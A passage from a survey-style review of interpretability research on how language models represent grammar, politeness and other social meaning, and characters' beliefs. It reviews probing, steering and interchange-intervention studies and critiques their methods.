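| Each word linked to the next | 48.9 | 2.9 |
| ELMo's word vectors without context | 26.8 | 54.3 |
| Word vectors averaged over the sentence, nearer words counting more | 51.7 | 54.3 |
| Word vectors passed through an untrained network | 59.8 | 64.4 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0 | 86.5 |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8 | 88.0 |
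| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5 | 89.4 |

The untrained network is the fairest comparison, as in Hewitt and Liang's study, and BERT-large scores 22.7 points higher. The information is also compact, since the probe became no more accurate when it could use more than 64 or 128 dimensions, although activations in BERT-large have 1,024.

Hewitt and Manning acknowledged that a more powerful probe would almost certainly parse better, but they chose to test only the strict hypothesis about distances. In his explanation, Hewitt added four sentences with more and more plural nouns between a singular subject and its verb. The subject and verb stayed close under the probe, even when the verb was incorrectly plural. But the recovered trees also had errors that no parser would make, such as attaching "the" to a verb, and Hewitt left a full study of agreement to later work.

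The first baseline in the table shows that nearly half of the links in this newspaper English join neighbouring words, so a probe can earn much of its score from adjacency alone. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) calls it unclear whether such probes find abstract syntax or rely on other statistical factors. It considers three: how far apart two words are, how deep they are in the tree, and how low a probability the model gave each word. An average over all links can't separate these explanations, and results for long links would be more useful.

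Distance also doesn't capture the direction or type of a grammatical relation. The distance between "chef" and "was" is the same in both directions, so it cannot show which word is the head. Nor does it distinguish a subject from an object. *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (2024) makes this criticism and argues for polar coordinates, which combine a distance with an angle.

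The basic finding extended beyond English. *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models* (2022) describes a 2020 study of multilingual BERT, a version of the model trained on Wikipedia text in 104 languages. The same linear probe recovered tree distances in every language in the study. English word order is therefore unlikely to explain the result, though adjacency could still help in any language where related words tend to be close together.

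### Holmes and the comparison of many models

By 2023 researchers had published many probing studies, but few were comparable. *Holmes*, by Waldis, Perlitz and colleagues, reviewed 274 studies covering 289 tasks and 161 models. Researchers had tried only three of those models on more than a fifth of the tasks. The *Holmes* benchmark contains 208 English datasets on 66 phenomena in morphology (the structure of words), syntax, semantics, reasoning and discourse. Waldis and colleagues ran it on 59 models, training linear probes on the last layer with five random seeds and using control tasks. Average selectivity, measured only for models with up to 200 million parameters, was 0.31 on a scale where a perfect probe scores 1.

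Probes did better on morphology and syntax than on the other three groups. Waldis and colleagues say this is because grammar often depends on nearby words, whereas a rhetorical relation may connect distant passages. This is plausible, but the datasets also differ in difficulty and number of labels, so a lower score for discourse is weak evidence that models encode less information about it.

The type of model made a surprisingly large difference. In an encoder such as BERT, each token can draw on the whole sentence, while in a decoder such as Llama it can draw only on the tokens before it. Among models with up to 220 million parameters, encoders won 52% of their comparisons with other models and decoders won 21%. Even the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 was worse than the small encoders at labelling the parts of speech of very common words.

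This may reflect when the information becomes available rather than how much grammar a decoder has learned. At the first word of "Book the flight", a decoder has not yet seen the words that identify "book" as a verb. A probe on a later token might detect that it is one. Probing the last layer could also put decoders at a disadvantage, since the activation there has to support a prediction of the next word. Hewitt and Manning's best results for BERT came from middle layers, and Waldis and colleagues acknowledge that the last layer gives an incomplete view.

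Within two model families, Pythia and T5, larger models did better. Scores for morphology and syntax jumped after about 0.5 billion parameters in Pythia and 1 billion in T5. Instruction tuning, the further training that teaches a model to follow requests, had less regular effects. Across 11 comparisons, it raised the rate of wins by an average of 10% for morphology and 5% for syntax, and lowered it by 3% for semantics. Waldis and colleagues take this as a sign that tuned models get better at mimicking language than at understanding it. For morphology, the change ranged from a loss of 8% in the smallest Llama 2 to a gain of 41% in UL2, a 20-billion-parameter model from Google.

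Waldis and colleagues also tested whether asking a model written questions could replace probing it. For tasks from BLiMP, the English collection of minimal pairs, they ranked models by their probe results and compared this with the ranking from another benchmark, which used written questions. The two rankings were almost unrelated (rank correlation 0.05), and most of the question-based scores were below chance. A model can fail such a question because it misunderstands the instructions, so its answers are a poor measure of what its activations contain.

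### Minimal pairs across languages

*Linguistic Minimal Pairs Elicit Linguistic Similarity in Large Language Models* (2024) lists counterparts to BLiMP in Chinese, Japanese, Indonesian, Russian and Dutch. Most work with such pairs has compared the probabilities that a model gives to the two sentences. Linyang He's method, introduced in *Decoding Probing* (2024), uses the model's activations instead. It follows the reasoning from neuroscience that if a classifier can tell from brain signals which kind of stimulus a person received, the signals must carry information about the difference. He passes both sentences of a pair through a model and trains a probe at each layer to tell the grammatical sentence from the ungrammatical one. Comparing layers shows where the probes begin to detect the difference.

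He and colleagues extended the method in *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects* (2024) to English, Chinese and German, and from grammar to meaning. They used Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B, each in a base version and a version tuned for chat. For the grammatical pairs, they compared three measures:

- whether the model gives the correct sentence a higher probability
- whether it picks that sentence in a multiple-choice question
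- whether a probe can identify it from the activations.

They report a discrepancy between performance, which the first two measure, and competence, which the probe measures. The terms come from linguistics, where competence is a speaker's unconscious knowledge of a language and performance is its use. Calling probe accuracy "competence" goes further than the data require, because a probe can succeed on information that the model never uses. The comparison still supports the finding from *Holmes* that a model's answers about grammar and its activations can give different impressions. Brennan, a co-author, describes a companion benchmark, XCOMPS, which applies the same design to concepts in several languages.

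A probe might learn only how the sentences in a particular collection were written. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* gives evidence against this, since its probes were trained on BLiMP and worked almost perfectly on separately built sentences. A more basic limit is that minimal pairs do not suit every construction. Agreement makes an ideal pair because changing "is" to "are" changes nothing else, but *Construction Grammar Provides Unique Insight into Neural Language Models* (2023) points out that many constructions have no such close partner. Minimal pairs therefore provide the most evidence about the phenomena that generative grammar, the tradition behind many of these tests, has studied most.

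### Evidence that models use grammar

Number agreement was an early target for causal experiments. Rocchetti and Ferrara describe a method that trains a linear probe for grammatical number, removes the direction the probe found, and repeats this until no linear probe can predict number from the activations. Together, the removed directions form a "number subspace". Researchers can delete this information or shift the activation of a singular noun towards the plural side. In Rocchetti and Ferrara's illustration, the model fills the gap in "The cat that chased the dog ___ sleeping" with "is", but predicts "are" after the activation of "cat" is shifted towards the plural.

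The changed word and the predicted word are in different positions, so the model has to move the altered number from "cat" to the gap, and the effect cannot come from a vector that directly makes "are" more likely. This is good evidence that the model uses the subject's grammatical number to choose the verb.

Two studies from 2025 investigated how general such mechanisms are. Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald examined English questions and relative clauses. In both "Which book did Ann read?" and "the book that Ann read", a phrase near the beginning is the object of a later verb, and most linguistic theories treat the two constructions as closely related. Interchange interventions indicated that models have shared mechanisms for these constructions, which would not be expected if they had only learned a separate word pattern for each.

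*Mechanistic Interpretability for Understanding Language Abilities in Large Language Models* reports that Brinkmann and colleagues found feature directions for grammatical concepts that are shared across several languages, even in models trained mainly on English text. The survey also describes Anthropic's work on Claude 3.5 Haiku, which found both language-specific groups of features and abstract pathways shared between languages. The shared proportion was greater in larger models. This work concerns multilingual processing in general, so it supports the finding about grammar only indirectly.

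For any of these experiments, the survey asks whether the effect survives a change of vocabulary, sentence template and distracting words.

### How the choice of linguistic theory changes the result

Linguists do not agree on a single correct tree for every sentence. Universal Dependencies (UD), the most widely used scheme across languages, links content words directly to each other. A variant called Surface-Syntactic Universal Dependencies (SUD) gives more prominence to function words such as auxiliaries and prepositions. In "the dog has chased the cat from the room", the root is "chased" in UD and "has" in SUD. UD links "chased" directly to "room", while SUD links them through "from", so the two words are one link apart in UD and two in SUD.

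In *Do Neural Language Models Show Preferences for Syntactic Formalisms?* (2020), Kulmizev, Ravishankar and colleagues fitted Hewitt and Manning's probes to UD and SUD trees in 13 languages, using ELMo and multilingual BERT. UD trees were easier to recover on average, by 3 percentage points at BERT's seventh layer and by 4 when the probe could combine all layers. In Italian and Japanese the gap was more than 10 points at some layers. SUD trees tended to be easier to recover in Basque, and neither scheme was clearly easier in Finnish, Korean or Turkish.

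The preference for UD may reflect the shape of the trees rather than a resemblance between UD and BERT's own grammar. SUD trees are taller because function words add extra steps, and UD's advantage tended to be larger in languages where SUD added more height (the correlation was 0.82). Kulmizev and colleagues checked whether SUD is simply harder to learn by training ordinary parsers on both schemes. The parsers scored 89.9% and 89.6%, with no significant difference. This rules out a general difficulty with SUD, but distance probes in particular could still do worse on tall trees. The preference may therefore come from the combination of model and probe.

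*A Matter of Framing* (Kuznetsov and Gurevych, 2020) found a similar dependence for semantic roles, the labels for who did what to whom. In "John gave Mary a book", John is the giver and Mary the recipient. PropBank uses a few numbered roles for all verbs, VerbNet defines roles for classes of verbs, and FrameNet has separate roles for each type of situation, such as buyer and seller in a purchase. The same English sentences were labelled under all three schemes, with 5 different roles in PropBank, 23 in VerbNet and 189 in FrameNet.

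Their probes learned how much weight to give each layer of multilingual BERT, separately for the verb and for the word whose role they predicted. For the second word, the probes relied mostly on the layers also used for dependency relations, whichever scheme supplied the labels. For the verb, the English PropBank probe relied on the same syntactic layers, but the VerbNet and FrameNet probes relied on lower layers associated with word identity. A researcher with only PropBank labels would therefore have concluded that BERT handles verbs in this task through syntax, while one with only FrameNet labels would have emphasised word meaning.

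In the German data, PropBank behaved like the other two schemes. Kuznetsov and Gurevych traced this to how the German labels were made. Annotators first used FrameNet, and others later converted those labels to PropBank. Two datasets with the same name and the same numbered labels therefore gave different results for the same model because their labels were made differently.

A defender of probing can reply that agreement between schemes is itself evidence, because the conventions of any one scheme cannot explain a finding that appears under several. Hewitt and Manning argued similarly for predicting distances instead of heads, since the model can then treat prepositions and auxiliaries differently from the annotators while still encoding roughly the same overall structure. The stable result for role-bearing words in Kuznetsov and Gurevych's study supports this reply, as does the similar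 position of the best layers for UD and SUD.

The agreement is stronger evidence the more independent the schemes are. Kulmizev and colleagues used SUD trees converted from UD, and the English role labels in all three schemes go back to one annotated collection, so an error in the original can pass into every version. Two schemes can also agree because both follow a surface property such as adjacency. Kuznetsov and Gurevych wrote that stable results across very different schemes would call for closer scrutiny of what the model encodes. Agreement is good evidence that a result is not a quirk of annotation, but researchers still need surface baselines to exclude the other explanations.

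### What is well supported and what remains disputed

The evidence that language models represent grammar is strongest for individual features and individual links between words. Linear probes can read parts of speech, number and much of the dependency tree from a trained model's activations. They recover trees much better from trained networks than from untrained ones, and this finding holds in many languages. Interventions show that models also use the information about number.

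Researchers still dispute whether this amounts to knowledge of abstract rules. The survey of language abilities takes the middle position that models reuse some mechanisms across grammatical tasks, but these mechanisms are spread over many components and depend on how often the model has seen the words involved. It cites evidence that models first learn frequent words and short sequences, and acquire rare and long-distance patterns only gradually. A rule in the linguist's sense should apply equally to rare and common nouns. The most direct test would be to repeat the interventions on number and on questions, using rare words and unusual sentence frames, and measure how much the effects weaken.

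## Politeness and other social meaning in language

"Send me the file" can be friendly from a sister and rude from a stranger, even though its syntax tree is the same. Labels for social meaning therefore depend on the situation and people's judgements as well as the words. Politeness is a good place to start because linguists have a detailed theory of it, and researchers have used that theory to build a large set of rated requests.

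### Brown and Levinson's theory

Most computational work on politeness uses the theory that Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson published in 1987. Its central idea is face, a person's public self-image. People want others to approve of them (positive face) and not impose on them (negative face). A face-threatening act puts one of these wishes at risk. For example, criticism threatens positive face, and a request threatens negative face. *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) summarises the four strategies a speaker can use. In each example below, the speaker wants a colleague to check a report.

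| Strategy | What the speaker does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Bald on record | Says it directly | "Check this report." |
| Positive politeness | Shows liking or solidarity | "You're so good at spotting mistakes. Shall we look at this together?" |
| Negative politeness | Reduces the imposition | "Sorry to bother you, but could you possibly look at this?" |
| Off record | Hints | "I never notice mistakes in my own reports." |

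The choice of strategy depends on the listener's power over the speaker, the social distance between them and the size of the request. Brown and Levinson add the three together to get the weight of the threat, and they expect speakers to use strategies further down the table as the weight increases. A language model could represent one part of this theory without the others. For example, it might represent that a letter is addressed to a judge but not use that information when it generates the wording.

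### How the theory becomes labels

Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, Sudhof and colleagues (2013), in *A computational approach to politeness with application to social factors*, collected requests between Wikipedia editors and between users of Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. They had people rate over 10,000 of these requests, each made up of two sentences, the second a question. For each request, five raters living in the United States imagined that a co-worker had emailed it to them, then moved a slider between "very impolite" and "very polite". The researchers put each rater's scores on a common scale and averaged the five scores for each request.

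The label measures how polite a request seems, but doesn't record the politeness strategy, either person's power or the size of the request. Because every rater imagined a co-worker, power and social distance were roughly constant. The corpus is therefore suitable for studying wording, but it can't show whether a model represents politeness differently in different situations.

Raters agreed mainly about extreme cases. In the Wikipedia data, all five agreed on whether a request was polite or impolite for 62% of the least polite quarter and 51% of the most polite quarter, but for only 8% and 3% of the two middle quarters. The researchers therefore trained their classifiers only on the outer quarters, and a probe that uses the same classes is neither trained nor tested on mildly polite requests.

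They also measured how politeness varied with particular markers. On their scale the average request scores 0, and the standard deviation is 0.7.

| Marker in the request | Average politeness |
|---|---|
| Gratitude | 0.87 |
| "Please" in mid-sentence | 0.49 |
| "Could you" or "would you" | 0.47 |
| Hedges such as "I suggest" | 0.14 |
| "Can you" or "will you" | 0.09 |
| "Please" at the start | −0.30 |
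| Direct start, as in "So can you retrieve it or not?" | −0.43 |

"Please" has opposite associations in different positions, probably because an initial "please" usually introduces a command.

### Separating politeness from "please"

On this corpus, a classifier that only counted words labeled 79.8% of the Wikipedia requests correctly, while a new group of human raters matched the original labels 86.7% of the time. The gap of about seven points leaves little room to test whether a probe detects more than vocabulary. The gap was larger when Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues trained the classifier on Wikipedia and tested it on Stack Exchange, where it scored 64.2% and people scored 80.9%, so testing a probe across the two sites is more informative. The baseline should also account for word position, because word counts alone treat "please" the same wherever it appears in a request.

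To stop a probe from relying on "could you please", a researcher could write equal numbers of four kinds of request.

| | Contains "could you please" | Contains no such marker |
|---|---|---|
| Considerate | "Could you please look at this whenever suits you?" | "No rush, but I'd love your opinion on this." |
| Rude | "Could you please read it properly this time?" | "Read it properly this time." |

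Words such as "properly" could still give the answer away, so the test sentences need new vocabulary too.

A researcher can also keep the request constant and change the situation. "Could you lend me your car?" might follow a sentence that identifies the listener as the speaker's sister or as a new neighbour. The theory predicts that people will find the request more presumptuous when the listener is the neighbour. The request is worded the same way in both cases, so any difference in the output of a probe on its last token must come from the context. To check that the probe has not just learned the word "neighbour", the researcher would test it on relationships that were not in the training data.

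Off-record requests are the hardest to write without changing the message's meaning. Li and colleagues had a model rewrite the same messages in all four strategies, and two researchers judged whether each rewrite kept the original meaning. Both said yes for 92% of the negative-politeness versions but only 8% of the off-record ones. The researchers often disagreed about meaning, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the theory would predict a large difference because a hint works by leaving part of the message unsaid.

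### What researchers have found inside models

In the first study of politeness inside a neural network, *Interpreting Neural Networks to Improve Politeness Comprehension*, Aubakirova and Bansal (2016) trained a small convolutional classifier on the 2013 corpus and collected the requests that activated each unit most strongly. Some units responded to known markers, such as "thanks for" or "would you". Others responded to two cues missing from the 2013 list of strategies, indefinite pronouns like "somebody" and punctuation, as in "now???". Adding these cues to the older classifier and removing some weaker pronoun features raised its accuracy on Wikipedia from 82.6% to 83.8%.

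The network itself reached 85.8%, although its filters covered only three to five words at a time. So a system that combines short phrases can come close to human accuracy on this corpus without any information about power or distance. The network scored 66.4% on Stack Exchange, less than two points above the word counter. Aubakirova and Bansal trained the network on politeness labels, so their results don't show whether a model learns politeness from predicting text.

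Searches of the preprint literature up to October 2026 found no probing, steering or feature study of politeness itself in a current language model. This fits the view in Bau Lab's course notes that domain-specific concepts are "vastly understudied". The closest work is a study of attention by Zarra and Chiheb, as described in *No Universal Courtesy* (Mehta, Saxena and colleagues, 2026). Zarra and Chiheb used 150 pairs of prompts and DistilGPT2, an 82-million-parameter model from 2019. They proposed that politeness markers bias the attention calculation, a hypothesis about the markers rather than politeness itself.

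There is more evidence on informal language. Kialy, Shtarkberg and Klein (2026), in *A Universal Vibe?*, studied Gemma-2-9B-IT, an open model from Google, with sparse autoencoders. These are networks trained without concept labels to rewrite an activation as a combination of a few features from a large set. The researchers chose English, Hebrew and Russian words that have both a literal and a slang sense, such as "fire" in "a big fire in London" and "That movie was straight fire". They took the activation at that word and scored each of 131,072 features:

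Δ = P(feature active | slang) − P(feature active | literal)

A feature active on 30% of slang uses and 5% of literal ones has a Δ of 0.25. The researchers listed the 100 features with the highest Δ in each language. At layer 20, ten features appeared on all three lists. When they shuffled the slang and literal labels 10,000 times, the average overlap was 0.74 features and the largest was seven. Most of the signal was still specific to one language, with 210 features appearing on only one list.

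They then steered the model with the average direction of the ten shared features. In six languages not used to choose the features, including Japanese and Amharic, average formality fell from 0.55 at the most formal setting to 0.25 at the most informal, on a scale from 0 to 1. Steering with random features did not have this effect. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, rated the formality. Its ratings correlated at 0.62 with human ratings in four languages, but nobody checked them against human ratings in five of the six new languages.

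Comparing slang and literal uses of the same word removes a serious confound, but others remain. Some features may respond to enthusiasm rather than slang, since "straight fire" is praise and a mention of a fire in London is not. Kialy and colleagues acknowledge that the two uses can differ in meaning, topic and emotion. About half the shared features also directly favour informal words such as "dudes" and "vibes", so steering may work partly by making slang more likely. However, the steered Russian and Hebrew texts used local expressions, which is evidence that steering does more than promote a fixed list of English words.

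Informality is different from rudeness. In Brown and Levinson's theory, slang between friends can be positive politeness because it signals that they belong to the same group. A change towards informality could therefore make a message both warmer and less deferential. High formality scores can also be misleading. In *Multi-property Steering of Large Language Models with Dynamic Activation Composition* (2024), one strongly steered output began "Upon having having having" and was still labelled "formal".

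Japanese honorifics are closer to the theory, because verb forms depend on who is speaking to whom and about whom. Braun (2026), in *Interpretable Cross-Lingual Alignment in Small Language Models*, tested TinySwallow-1.5B, a small Japanese model, on 56 pairs of situations. One situation might be a junior employee addressing a client's senior manager. A linear probe at the last token before the reply identified the kind of situation with 95.9% accuracy, compared with 64.1% for a random direction. The model had not yet written any honorific, so the probe may have detected something like power or social distance. It may also have detected words such as "client", and Braun did not report a word-count baseline.

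Braun also reports that the model's preferred reply changed with the situation in 93% of the honorific pairs, but this is inconsistent with the accuracies in the same table, 55.4% and 33.9%. With those accuracies, at most 89% of preferences could change if the same reply is correct in both situations, and at most 79% if the correct reply changes too. The accuracies may come from scores that Braun had not corrected for reply length. Until someone resolves this inconsistency, only the probe result is usable.

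The study is more convincing about its failures. A probe for indirect refusals reached 95.3% accuracy, but the model's preference changed in only 43% of pairs, and Braun concluded that the probe had picked up a flaw in the dataset. For verbs that depend on whether someone belongs to the speaker's group, even the best of 28 layers scored only 37.6%, well below the 50% expected from guessing. Braun inferred that the model works out this contrast while writing its reply. A simpler explanation is that the two members of a pair were often split between the training and test sets, so a probe that recognised their shared content would predict the wrong label. Braun proposed a steering method but did not run it.

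### Evidentiality, implicature and irony

Some languages build evidentiality, the marking of a statement's source, into their grammar. In Turkish, "Ahmet Ali'yi gördü" ("Ahmet saw Ali") usually presents the event as something the speaker witnessed, while "Ahmet Ali'yi görmüş" presents it as inferred or reported. Searches found no study of how language models represent evidentiality internally.

In a behavioural study, *Benchmarking Source-Sensitive Reasoning in Turkish*, Karakaş and Şimşek (2026) asked 75 native speakers to complete sentences about second-hand information. Some sources were reliable, such as a text message from the local council, and others were less reliable, such as the lady next door. Among completions with one of the two suffixes, speakers used the "witnessed" suffix 67.7% of the time for reliable sources and 51.8% for unreliable ones. The source's reliability therefore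 affects the choice of suffix even when the speaker did not witness the event.

Karakaş and Şimşek gave ten models a larger set of similar sentences. In the open fill-in task, Gemma-3-27B-IT fell from 98.5% to 88.9%, a change in the same direction as in humans, but Orbita-v0.1 rose from 67.5% to 81.5%. Two models used only the "witnessed" suffix. They may not represent how reliable the source is, or they may represent it and still use the more common suffix. A probe on the activation just before the missing word could distinguish these explanations.

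Implicature is what a speaker means beyond the literal words, as when "It's cold in here" is a request to close the window. The closest work on model internals is *They Infer What You Meant* (2026), which probes six models for communicative intent and concludes that the models represent intent more reliably than they act on it. It uses phrasings matched on the surface, holds out one phrasing at a time when training the probe, and compares the probe with a word-count baseline.

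The closest work found for irony is on steering. *Cross-Lingual Steering for Figurative Language Generation* (2026) warns that irony and sarcasm depend strongly on culture and conversation, so steered text may be inappropriate or easy to misread. Even successful steering would show only that a model can be made to write figuratively, not that it can recognise irony in someone else's sentence.

### Behaviour that internal studies would have to explain

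Recent studies of politeness have mostly examined models' inputs and outputs. In *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production*, Zhao and Hawkins (2025) asked people and models to give feedback on performances of varying quality, with the goal of being informative, kind or both. When choosing from a fixed set of replies, models with at least 70 billion parameters generally came closer to human choices than smaller models did. GPT-4o's choices correlated with people's at 0.75, and Llama-3.1-8B's at 0.11. In free writing, evaluators preferred the models' replies to the human ones in 66% of comparisons. But the models overused negative politeness, such as hedging, where people would have built rapport with a compliment. The models in the writing task date from 2024, so newer ones may behave differently.

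In another behavioural study, Li and colleagues found the opposite tendency in agents running on a DeepSeek model and playing Werewolf, a game in which players try to identify hidden enemies. The agents made 88% of their face-threatening remarks bald on record. Rewriting one player's remarks more politely had no detectable effect on how much the others trusted that player. The difference from the feedback study may come from the model, the setting or the game software, which first records each remark as a structured statement and then turns it into a sentence. A study of the model's internals could test whether the agents represented the politeness of a remark but ignored it, or never represented it.

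The most effective tone also varies by language. In another behavioural test, Mehta and colleagues compared 22,500 prompts and responses from five models. English prompts worked best when they were courteous or direct, Hindi prompts when they were deferential and indirect, and Spanish prompts when they were assertive. Models may share a representation of politeness across languages but respond to it differently in each, or they may have learned separate associations for particular phrases. Steering models with a politeness direction from English and measuring its effect in Hindi and Spanish would help to distinguish these explanations.

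Translation from English into a language with honorifics provides another test, because the model must choose a level of respect that the English text doesn't state. For the behavioural experiment in *Women, Infamous, and Exotic Beings* (2025), models wrote an English paragraph about an invented person and then translated it into Hindi or Bengali. An interchange intervention could replace the activations for a famous person with those for an unknown one. If the model uses social standing to choose the honorific, the verb forms should change while the events in the paragraph stay the same.

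## Theory of mind, or tracking what others believe

In psychology, theory of mind is the ability to attribute mental states, such as beliefs, desires and intentions, to oneself and others. Most research on it inside language models concerns belief. A story can give a character a false belief, so a model that answers from the facts will give a different answer from one that answers from the character's belief.

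### The false-belief test

Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner published the standard test for children in 1983. A child watches a character put an object in one place and leave. Someone moves the object while the character is away, and the child then says where the character thinks it is. The child has to keep the character's belief separate from the facts to name the old place, and a child who names the new place has answered from their own knowledge.

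Researchers give language models the same test as a written story. For Michal Kosinski's study, an assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote 40 new stories, so that a model could not have memorised them. GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-old children do, according to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026). But a correct answer may mean little, as Tomer Ullman showed in 2023. In one of the usual stories, a character finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and believes the label. Ullman made the bag transparent, so the character could see the popcorn. In many such cases, GPT-3.5 passed the original test but failed the altered one. *Understanding Large Language Models* partly excuses these failures because a model trained only on text has never seen a transparent bag.

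A correct answer can also come from a rule that ignores belief. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, used stories in which Anna paints a cup blue, Ben paints it red and Carol sees only one of them. A Qwen model with 3 billion parameters gave the right colour for Carol's belief 87% of the time, but its accuracy was 28 points higher when the painter she saw acted last, so its answers depended partly on which colour came last. In another test, a model of the same size had to complete a sentence about what one character thinks another believes. It scored 94% when the story contained a single colour, which it could copy, but 28% when the story contained two, below the 50% expected from guessing between them.

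Larger models do better on stories that rule out these shortcuts. Steele and colleagues found that three models with 7 billion parameters solved the painting task whichever painter acted last. They cite *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026), in which Trott and colleagues tested 41 open models and found that larger ones were more sensitive to what a character could know. These results rule out particular shortcuts, but they are still based on the models' inputs and outputs. *A formal definition and meta-model for a machine theory of mind* (2026) cites work suggesting that a model may be able to solve current benchmarks without explicitly simulating mental states.

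### Probing for a character's belief

In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) looked for belief in the activations of Mistral-7B-Instruct. Their stories came from BigToM, a collection built from templates. In one story, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a co-worker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version and misses it in the other. The researchers added a statement about the milk to each version. They trained one linear probe to predict whether the statement was true from Noor's point of view, and another to predict whether it was actually true.

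| Noor sees the swap | Statement | True for Noor | True in fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | The pitcher contains almond milk | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | The pitcher contains oat milk | No | No |
| No | The pitcher contains almond milk | No | Yes |
| No | The pitcher contains oat milk | Yes | No |

This design guards well against simple word cues. Noor believes half of the statements about almond milk, and half of the statements in stories where she misses the swap. The answer depends on both which milk the statement names and whether Noor saw the swap, so a linear predictor that adds up word counts should do no better than chance.

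Zhu and colleagues fitted the probes to the output of each attention head at the last token. Probes for the facts were accurate at many heads. Probes for Noor's belief were no better than chance at most heads, but a group in the middle layers gave more than 80% accuracy on validation examples. The model itself answered 95% of questions correctly when the character had seen the change, but only 33% when the character had missed it. The character's belief could therefore be read from some heads, even though the model mostly answered from the facts.

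The researchers then steered those heads in the direction that a joint probe associated with "true for the protagonist, false in fact". Mistral's accuracy on false beliefs rose from 33% to 66%, and its accuracy on true beliefs fell from 95% to 85%. It got both versions right in 58% of stories, up from 31%, so it became better at telling the versions apart. Random directions had little effect. In a second model, DeepSeek-7B, accuracy on false beliefs rose from 47% to 74%, but the share of stories with both versions right only rose from 37% to 38%. Steering seems mainly to have pushed that model's answers towards the outdated state.

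The directions also helped somewhat on other questions. When Mistral had to predict what the character would do next, it got both versions right 33% of the time, up from 26%. When it had to infer the belief from the character's actions, the share rose from 16% to 22%. The labels for the other probe are the facts of the story, so it shows only that those facts can be read from the model, although Zhu and colleagues describe it as reading the model's own belief.

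*Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations* (Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2024) extended the work to 12 models from the Pythia and Llama 2 families. Probes for the facts generally succeeded from the first layers, while probes for the protagonist's belief became accurate only in the middle layers. Accuracy increased with model size and with fine-tuning for chat, which helped the smaller models most.

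As a control, Bortoletto and colleagues shuffled the labels, and the probes' accuracy fell to chance. This is weak evidence because random labels have no pattern that carries over to new stories. They also compressed the activations to a few dimensions, and the probes kept most of their accuracy. This second control is more informative because it leaves the probes much less room to memorise.

They also changed the prompt in four ways. They added ten random tokens, specified that the statement referred to the end of the story, stated the protagonist's initial belief outright, or added an irrelevant statement from another story. Changes that did not affect the meaning could lower the probes' accuracy for the protagonist's belief. A representation this sensitive to wording does not meet Bau's proposed criterion that a concept in a network should keep the same role when the phrasing changes.

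### The lookback mechanism

Probes can locate information about a belief without showing how the model computes that information. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, by Nikhil Prakash and colleagues, including Bau, proposes an algorithm for the whole computation. The paper tests the algorithm's steps with interchange interventions, which replace an activation with one recorded while the model processes a matched second input. The paper dates from 2025 and appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026.

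Existing stories were hard to use because changing one detail often made the rest incoherent. Prakash and colleagues therefore wrote CausalToM, a set of story templates that they filled from lists of 103 characters, 21 objects and 23 contents. In a typical story, Bob and Carla work in a restaurant. Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The question is "What does Bob believe the bottle contains?" Under the prompt's instructions, characters form beliefs only about actions they perform or observe, and the answer is "unknown" when a character has no belief.

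The researchers studied three models that scored over 80% on stories both with and without sentences about who can see whom: Llama-3-70B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Many other models did much worse. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 31% and Gemma-3-27B-IT 39% on stories that included such sentences. Each experiment used 80 examples that the model had answered correctly, so the results describe how these models succeed but don't explain why others fail.

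In a lookback, the model keeps two copies of the same identifying information. It stores one copy, the address, with the information to be retrieved, the payload. It stores the other copy, the pointer, at a later token. Attention then matches the pointer to the address to retrieve the payload. The proposed steps for the question about Bob's bottle are as follows.

1. The model gives each character, object and drink an ordering ID, a code for whether it is the first or second of its kind in the story. Bob, the bottle and beer are each first. Carla, the cup and coffee are each second.
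2. At the word "beer", the model stores copies of the IDs for Bob and the bottle, which form an address. The payload beside them is the ID for "first drink". The word "coffee" receives the matching information for Carla and the cup.
3. The question mentions Bob and the bottle, so copies of their IDs move to the last token of the prompt and act as a pointer. In the binding lookback, this pointer matches the address at "beer" and retrieves the ID for "first drink", but not yet the word itself.
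4. In the answer lookback, the ID for "first drink" becomes a pointer. It matches the ID at "beer" and retrieves the word "beer" as the answer.

If the question were about Bob and the cup, no drink would have an address with that pair of IDs, and the correct answer would be "unknown".

The table shows where Prakash and colleagues located each piece of information in Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers.

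| Layers | Tokens | Information |
|---|---|---|
| 20–34 | Characters and objects in the story | Their ordering IDs |
| 33–38 | The two drinks | The address for the binding lookback, and the drink's own ID |
| By 34 | Last token | The IDs of the character and object in the question |
| 34–52 | Last token | The ID of the correct drink |
| 52–56 | Last token | The answer lookback takes place |
| After 56 | Last token | The word for the correct drink |

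### A swap that produces a third answer

The most persuasive experiment tests the last two steps. Suppose the question about the original story is what Carla believes the cup contains. The answer is "coffee", the second drink. Another story reverses the order of the people and containers and uses new drinks. Carla now comes first and fills her cup with tea, so the answer becomes "tea". The researchers copy the last token's activation from the tea story into the model's run on the coffee story.

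When they copied the activation after layer 56, the output was "tea" in all 80 cases, as expected if the activation already held the answer. When they copied it between layers 34 and 52, the output was consistently "beer". Neither run had produced that answer, and the tea story does not mention beer.

Several simpler explanations predict other answers. If the activation held the word "tea", the model would output "tea". If it held only the names in the question, the output would remain "coffee", because both questions are about Carla and the cup. Only an activation that means "the first drink", whatever that drink is, leads to "beer". The hypothesis predicted "beer" in advance, so a chance success is unlikely. The effect also appeared when the researchers swapped the entire activation. This version of the experiment needs no trained map, so Sutter and colleagues' objection that a flexible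 map can create a perfect score doesn't apply.

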